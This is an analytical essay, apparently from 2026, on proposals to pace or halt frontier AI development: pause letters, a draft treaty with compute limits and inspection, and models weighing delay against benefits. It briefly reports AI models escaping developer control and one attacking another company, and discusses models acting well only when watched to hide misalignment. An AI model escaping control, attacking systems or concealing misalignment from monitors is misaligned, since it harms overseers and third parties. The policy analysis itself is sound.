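| Main concern | Capabilities are improving faster than safety | AI may go beyond what people can control |
| Law | Federal law, with power to block training, internal use and release | Shared industry standards; the essay by Altman and Brockman names no government overseer |
| Numbers | A wait of 60 to 90 days; no shared measure of capability named by 30 November | Perplexity and other measurements; an industry standard would set the first limit |
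| Timing | Legislation now, with some voluntary delays already under way | Limits before the next large advances, which Pachocki thinks could begin in 2027 |

Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, backed Amodei's call in September without committing the company to any law, number or date. At the end of November, Mowshowitz was urging both Google and Anthropic to publish their perplexity scores. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve a few days later. Google's rapid releases that autumn don't show any slowing, though they don't contradict Hassabis's endorsement, which concerned capabilities.

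### Limits that bind nobody yet

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, considers Altman's warning material for a satirical newspaper because Altman runs one of the companies that could slow AI down. Amodei's principles outline a law that does not exist, and OpenAI's common limits depend on an agreement that nobody has signed. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for everybody. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

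Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about. Karpf argues that Amodei was very worried, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because banks obey supervisors when the government can impose serious penalties.

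The best reply is that Amodei is asking for exactly those penalties. A company that limits only itself may just lose ground to the others, so he wants a law that would let officials stop training runs, including Anthropic's. The companies have made some sacrifices in the meantime. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Besides delaying its next pretraining run, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

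These steps are good evidence that the leaders mean some of what they say, but they do not answer Karpf. Each company chose its own delay and can end it. Investors do not seem to have minded either, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the steps. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Outsiders can see whether it resumes on time, but they can judge whether it should have resumed only if the company says beforehand what would satisfy it.

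## The case for halting the development of stronger systems

People who want a halt doubt that companies can learn to control advanced AI while they keep making it more capable. They would stop development first and let it resume only after a set time or once somebody had shown it was safe. Their best-known early attempt to win a halt came in 2023, more than three years before the leading companies began to endorse pacing.

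### The pause letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute published it on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research would continue and that people could keep using models already on the market.

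The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They feared a flood of propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs and, eventually, the loss of human control over civilisation. They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide such matters. OpenAI had recently said that developers might at some point have to limit their computing power, and the signatories agreed and said that point had come.

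The institute lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Decoder also found three researchers from Google's DeepMind on the list.

No laboratory paused in response. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the work as "still charging ahead". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom". But OpenAI may have done part of what the signatories asked, for its own reasons. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed, guessed in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that early tests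 had disappointed OpenAI. If Altman's statement was accurate, the leading company went about as long as the letter had asked without training GPT-5, but the industry did not use that time to write the shared rules that were the purpose of the pause.

### Too much alarm, or too little

The letter's first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the signatories of feeding "AI hype" about imaginary digital minds while ignoring harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data on a mass scale, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They rejected the idea that society's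 "only choice is how fast to run", and wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

A pause in training would have done little about those harms, since it would have left existing models in use. Mitchell also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Developers still have no agreed measure of a model's power, as the objections to OpenAI's perplexity proposal show. The charge that the dangers were imaginary is weaker, since the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a small-scale example of the kind of failure of control the signatories had feared.

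Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the signatories understated the danger and were "asking for too little to solve it". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

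Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They report in *Why They're Worried* that almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and that a large majority did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". People signed to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful.

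The sample is small and leaves out everyone who shared the worries but declined to sign. It still shows that a count of signatures can greatly overstate support for a specific policy. The letter did better as a warning. Axios credits it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and Marcus gives it some credit for the attention AI then got from governments. It is hard to say how much credit the letter deserves, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI at the same time.

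### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement demanding a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories would keep the ban until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. They also required "strong public buy-in", so the public could refuse a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it was safe.

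The proposed 2025 ban puts the burden of proof on developers because it would last until both of its conditions were met, whereas the 2023 proposal would have let companies resume after six months unless somebody extended the pause. The 2025 signatories did not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Their ban also targets superintelligence, which does not exist yet, while the 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models. On a narrow reading of the ban, companies could keep training stronger models until one turned out to be superintelligent, and nobody can reliably predict which one that will be.

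Even signatories disagree about whether the demand is a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

The statement drew unusually broad support. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Fortune (2025) also listed Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as a signatory. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a public consensus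 gives people a reason to work out the details.

Some US lawmakers want to go further. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that they had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". A permanent ban is much harder to defend than a conditional one because it would remain in force even if researchers solved the safety problem.

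### What the public said it wanted

The institute released the statement alongside a poll of 2,000 US adults, which Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable.

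Tegmark overstated the results when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but the other 95% include people who were unsure and people who would leave the matter to normal business decisions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 16% of adults supported either normal business development or the fastest possible development of superhuman AI.

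The respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers thought such AI could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. People who had never thought about superintelligence may have been reacting to that text. However, 67% of respondents considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

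A Future of Life Institute poll suggests that most Americans want more caution on AI than they are getting, but it is a poor guide to whether they would choose a halt or slower development. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development. The figures total 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both.

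Of the respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But respondents who worked in AI were less worried, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the articles of a proposed treaty that the United States and China would lead. In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues presented the treaty as an example of how the prohibition in the October statement could work in practice.

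Scher and colleagues argue for a halt partly because the risk is so large. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry is allowed to run a risk anywhere near 10%. They also think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that developers cannot count on AI to solve the problem for them, because a weak model may not be able to and a model strong enough to succeed may itself be dangerous. Since nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, they would stop development well before that point.

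However large the risk, a treaty is justified only if a halt would reduce the danger by more than careful pacing would. Researchers could still study dangerous behaviour in real models, as Amodei wants, because the treaty would let people keep using existing ones. But they would lose the chance to test their methods on more capable models.

The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model.

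| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The technical body that runs the treaty could allow exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars. The limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit, to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

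To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move its large chip clusters into facilities that inspectors could visit. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Factories would report new chips as they made them. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and spot checks of declared work to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

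The figure of 16 follows from simple arithmetic. A run of *C* operations on *n* chips, each performing *r* useful operations per second, takes

*C*/(*n* × *r*)

seconds. With *r* at about 10^15, which assumes low-precision arithmetic at half the chip's top speed, 16 chips reach 10^22 operations in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small cluster could therefore do minor work unobserved, but would find it impractical to train a banned model.

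That holds only while training methods stay the same. Each year, developers have been finding ways to reach a given level of capability with about a third of the operations needed the year before. The table shows how far the requirement would fall for a model that needs 10^24 operations today if this continued.

| Further progress in methods | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 2 years |
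| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 4 years | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After a few more years, governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. These bans would reduce the capability overhang, the stock of computing power and ideas that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when a halt ends. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

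A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and they could do the same to countries that had never joined. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a long record of success and governments could control misuse.

Scher and colleagues admit that under a halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and secrets could leak through inspections. They concede that no government is ready to sign an agreement, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

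### Pausing before the talks

The AI Futures Project would stop sooner. In December 2026 Lifland argued that AI research should pause before any talks, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. Negotiators would then seek a deal, for which Lifland lists the draft treaty as one of two models. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The United States would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

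Scher and colleagues think a unilateral American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The talks would have to move fast by the standards of arms control, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up could prolong them. Lifland's fallback limits the damage, but someone in Washington would have to decide when the talks had failed. The threat to resume might also help the negotiations, because China could not count on the pause lasting.

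Lifland and Amodei both prefer to stay ahead of China if no agreement is possible. They disagree mainly about whether the pause or the agreement should come first, and about how much time safety research needs. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the waiting periods Amodei recommends would provide only months of extra time, which helps explain why it asks for more.

### Hidden projects

A country might sign the treaty and keep training in secret. Scher and colleagues respond that data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

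By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in 12 days, but a run a hundred times larger would take more than three years. A secret project could break the limit but would struggle to get far beyond it without better methods. The research ban is harder to verify than the limit on chips, since a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers, whom member countries would protect and offer asylum.

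The draft's main weakness may be its age. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could let people run them fairly freely. METR now attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. If permitted chips can run a model that does forbidden research, inspectors have to monitor what people use the model for, as well as whether they are training a new one. Scher and colleagues foresaw that this would require more intrusive controls. The change in what models can do supports their warning that delay makes a halt harder, but also means their draft might no longer be enough.

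### Power for the enforcers

The treaty would let governments track chips and researchers, and a repressive government could abuse that. Scher and colleagues accept this danger and suggest narrow legal powers, international checks and openness as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon. But if it is decades away, or if AI remains a normal technology, the treaty would create the surveillance without preventing a comparable concentration of power.

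The draft also gives the United States and China much more power than other countries. They would initially be the only members of the executive council, which acts by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had launched an unjustified attack. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of who leads in AI, and no treaty is likely to work without both countries. Each would also continue to spy on the other, so it would still have some information about the other's activities after a veto.

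The plan to use force is the hardest part to defend. Under the draft treaty, members promise not to treat a measured strike against a forbidden project as a provocation, but countries outside the treaty make no such promise. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more likely to deter, and cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China, the countries most able to build a superintelligence in secret, both do. Bombing a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war.

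## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

Delaying advanced AI, whether by a halt or by slower development, gives people time to make it safer. But during the delay, some people will die of diseases AI might have cured. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how fast safety work reduces the danger.

### The break-even rate

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose that advanced AI would either end all those deaths as soon as it arrived or kill everyone. During a year's delay, 60 million people would die. If the delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.75 points.

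Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) uses the same death rate. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks safety work could easily exceed the break-even rate for years, though maybe not for decades.

A high risk makes the test easier to pass. If *p* is the risk that remains after the delay, the exact break-even reduction is

0.75% × (1 − *p*).

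At a remaining risk of 50%, that is less than 0.4 points, because about half the people who died waiting would have died anyway when the AI arrived. A low risk can justify only a short delay. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, a delay of more than about 16 months can't be worthwhile, even if it removes the whole risk. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would hold AI back over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast that risk is falling.

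The break-even rate also depends on what AI would do for people and on what one counts.

| What AI would do, and what counts | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| End all deaths at once; lives count | 0.75 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths; lives count | 0.37 points |
| Give each person ten more years; years of life count | 0.15 points |
| Give each person about 1,400 years; years of life count | 0.75 points |
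| Protect humanity from other threats; only its survival counts | 0.1 points |

If deaths fell to zero over ten years rather than all at once, a year's delay would still lead to 60 million additional deaths, because the whole decline would start a year later. Those additional deaths would just come later. There would be fewer of them if ordinary medicine would have prevented some by then, or if weaker AI can find many of the cures during the delay.

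Counting years of life rather than deaths changes the result if AI cures diseases without stopping ageing. If it gave each person ten more years, the 60 million people who die waiting would lose 600 million years. A catastrophe would take about 50 years from the average person (the 40 they can expect now plus the extra ten), or 410 billion years in total, so the delay would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.15 percentage points. But if AI stopped ageing, somebody who died waiting would lose as many centuries as somebody who died in the catastrophe, and the break-even figure would return to 0.75 points.

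Counting future generations lowers the rate further, because a catastrophe would end humanity, unlike a year of ordinary deaths. On this view, delay is harmful mainly because it prolongs humanity's exposure to other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts the chance that these threats destroy civilisation at 0.1% a year. That figure could rise during a delay if existing AI models make biological weapons easier to build. Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole.

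### How much risk economic growth is worth

AI could also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a risk of extinction those gains would justify.

In his simpler model, the world can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra money does less for them, so eventually they should stop. They should do so when

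*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and the average person consumes around $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should continue until *v* reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's.

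- If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich, after 40 years. By then the chance of extinction has added up to 33%.
- If *γ* is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. They should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

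If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is below today's value of life, so the world should not start at all.

Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk worth taking for each of three possible permanent benefits from AI: growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, that faster growth plus a halved death rate, or immediate unlimited consumption.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate |
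|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For anyone with a *γ* of 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk depends on medicine, because extra money soon loses its value while extra years of life do not. With a *γ* of 2, growth alone could not justify a 10% risk of extinction, but growth and a halved death rate together could. In earlier surveys, many AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

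Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. It falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. A limit that high means that the world with AI is worth about eleven times as much in the model as the world without it, because the model barely discounts the future and a lower death rate makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example, where AI only doubles the length of each life, Jones finds that a risk of up to 50% would be acceptable. Few people who care about humanity's survival for its own sake would accept even that. Jones acknowledges that, in the models, the death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, though many people feel that extinction is worse.

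The models compare using AI with not using it, and leave out the possibility that waiting makes it safer. A risk below the cutoff may therefore be worth taking eventually but not yet. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In corrected code from August 2025, some pause is best for certain parameter values.

### When to operate

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats waiting as the main question. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal if the patient waits too long, and a better surgeon may soon be available.

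He counts only people who are alive now. They can expect about 40 more years on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them a longer expected life as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

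Such high limits say little about the present dispute, since hardly anyone who wants a delay wants to do without superintelligence forever. Bostrom's timing model is more useful. In its basic version, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and the best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *k* is the speed of safety progress (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). Bostrom sets *m*₀ at one in 40 and *m*₁ at one in 1,400. With these values and the risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk reaches 19%.

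Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is much too high. It is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year, which is 0.75%. That share is low because the world's population is young, and the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age. Bostrom's figure therefore exaggerates how many of them would die during a delay of a few years, while 0.75% understates how many would die over decades. The table applies the formula to both rates.

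| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The death rate matters more when safety progress is slower. Correcting it lengthens the wait from eight months to about a decade, a bigger change than most of the refinements in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* make. In the paper, discounting the future at 3% a year also lengthens the wait, from eight months to 2.6 years. But if safety work achieves almost nothing, the basic model favours launching at once unless the risk is extremely high, because people would die while waiting for little or no gain in safety.

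Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause in that scenario lasts about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 16 months if it starts at 20% or 50%, and just over six years if it starts at 80%. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is for developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it fully.

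That advice depends on the system being safe to study before deployment, but even then thieves could steal it or it could act against its developers. If AI is also speeding up its own development, there may be very little time between when a system becomes useful to study and when it becomes uncontrollable.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent". The description is partly fair, because in many of the scenarios Bostrom favors reaching advanced AI sooner than we otherwise would. But if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in the basic model is longer than the one Amodei recommends. A more serious limitation, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that the paper leaves out future generations.

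An average also hides disagreements among people now alive. Someone who is 80 or gravely ill has much less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom and Jones both conclude that poorer people have more reason to accept the gamble, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Nobody in the current dispute has proposed a way to weigh these groups' interests against each other.

### What researchers would do with the time

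All these calculations depend on how fast safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Amodei expects that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

The two could agree about the rate of progress and still disagree about how long to delay, because their goals differ. Suppose that the risk is 40% and halves every year. It falls to 10% after two years but takes more than five to reach 1%. Another year would then remove 0.5 percentage points, which is below the break-even rate for people now alive but well above the rate of 0.1 for humanity's survival. Much of the case for waiting many years therefore depends on valuing future generations, unless safety work is slow or the starting risk is very high.

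*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on the unknown rate at which safety research reduces risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes two figures from the AI Futures Project: a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the risk near 1% a month and to delay development by at most a year. To keep both promises, safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57, which means halving it about 5.8 times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the year's delay). If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

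In one plan, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose all the service they would have received in the first two years. These numbers express judgements in a consistent form and are not evidence that the judgements are right. But they show that a one-year delay could be very valuable and still leave a risk that few people would call small.

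A pause also leaves existing models in use. Gan separates the danger of moving to a stronger model, which a pause removes, from the danger of having the current one in the world, which adds up month by month. A slower schedule therefore has to allow enough extra safety work to make up for the added months of exposure.

AI can do some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents looked for ways to train a model out of ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass its safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used,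 to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. The comparison with people favoured the agents, since each person had only one attempt at submitting a method. Still, the experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety work where a reliable test already exists.

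We learn much less from it about problems that have no such test. A superintelligence might behave well only because it knew people were watching, and then better scores could mean that it had become better at hiding misalignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how a whole research programme could go wrong in this way even if the AI sabotaged nothing. Alignment research includes many tasks with no clear right answer, and people and agents could both miss the same systematic errors, leaving developers with a convincing argument that an unsafe model was safe.

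Extra time seems most valuable for work that is hard to automate, such as inventing better tests and checking what AI agents have produced. Carlsmith notes that time would matter even if AI did nearly all the research, because the agents need time too. He favours using a slowdown for automated safety research, and warns that a ban on most AI work may leave too little computing power for that research.

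Another use of the time, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment themselves. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human biology. Copying human brains into computers could eventually produce researchers who work fast and have human motives, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on this directly. Amodei also wants more time for public debate about how society should use AI. That is a reasonable goal, but it is harder to tell when a society has debated enough than when a model has passed a test.

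### What builds up during a pause

A pause could leave the world worse prepared if it created a large capability overhang, because companies could use all the chips and methods they had built up as soon as the pause ended.

The size of the overhang depends on which inputs keep growing during a pause. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these rates determine how much more effective computing power developers could put into a training run when the pause ends.

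| What keeps growing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 11 times | 128 times |
| Chips only | 4 times | 16 times |
| Methods only | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Neither | No change | No change |

The true figures would probably be lower. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which a pause would restrict, and companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. But chips that serve customers also count, because a company can switch them to training when the rules change.

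A pause doesn't make the final total larger, because at the same rates developers could have used 128 times as much after two years without one. But without a pause, they would have built several models along the way, and people could have learned from each. The overhang objection is therefore strongest if the inputs keep growing, the limit ends all at once, and people would have learned something from the missing models that they couldn't learn by studying existing ones.

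Regulators could avoid the jump by raising the limit in steps. If they let training runs double in size every three months after a one-year pause, counting better methods as well as chips, developers would need ten to eleven months to use up the elevenfold increase. Carlsmith prefers this kind of system, with checks before each new level of capability, to a single pause followed by a resumed race. But it would be hard to maintain, because every company with idle chips would have a reason to demand bigger steps.

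Extra chips can make a delay safer. In Gan's model, a laboratory that starts its development programme a year late has four times as many chips. It can then work at the originally planned pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. The extra chips become dangerous only if the laboratory speeds up to catch up.

Better methods are harder to manage because they can help people who ignore the pause. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan calculates how long two rival countries would keep to a pause. As computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the level where development paused, so the other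 has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9.

Methods and chips also keep spreading before any pause begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by the time they decide to. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to pause late. Safety research may be most productive during a late pause, but by then more people may be able to continue AI development without permission.

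## Whether holding a model back from the public reduces the danger

A company that wants to slow its research has to worry about its rivals, but it can decide on its own not to release a model it has already built. Anthropic withheld a model in April 2026 because it feared people would use it for cyberattacks. But three months later, a model that OpenAI had never meant to release attacked another company.

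### Mythos goes to selected defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

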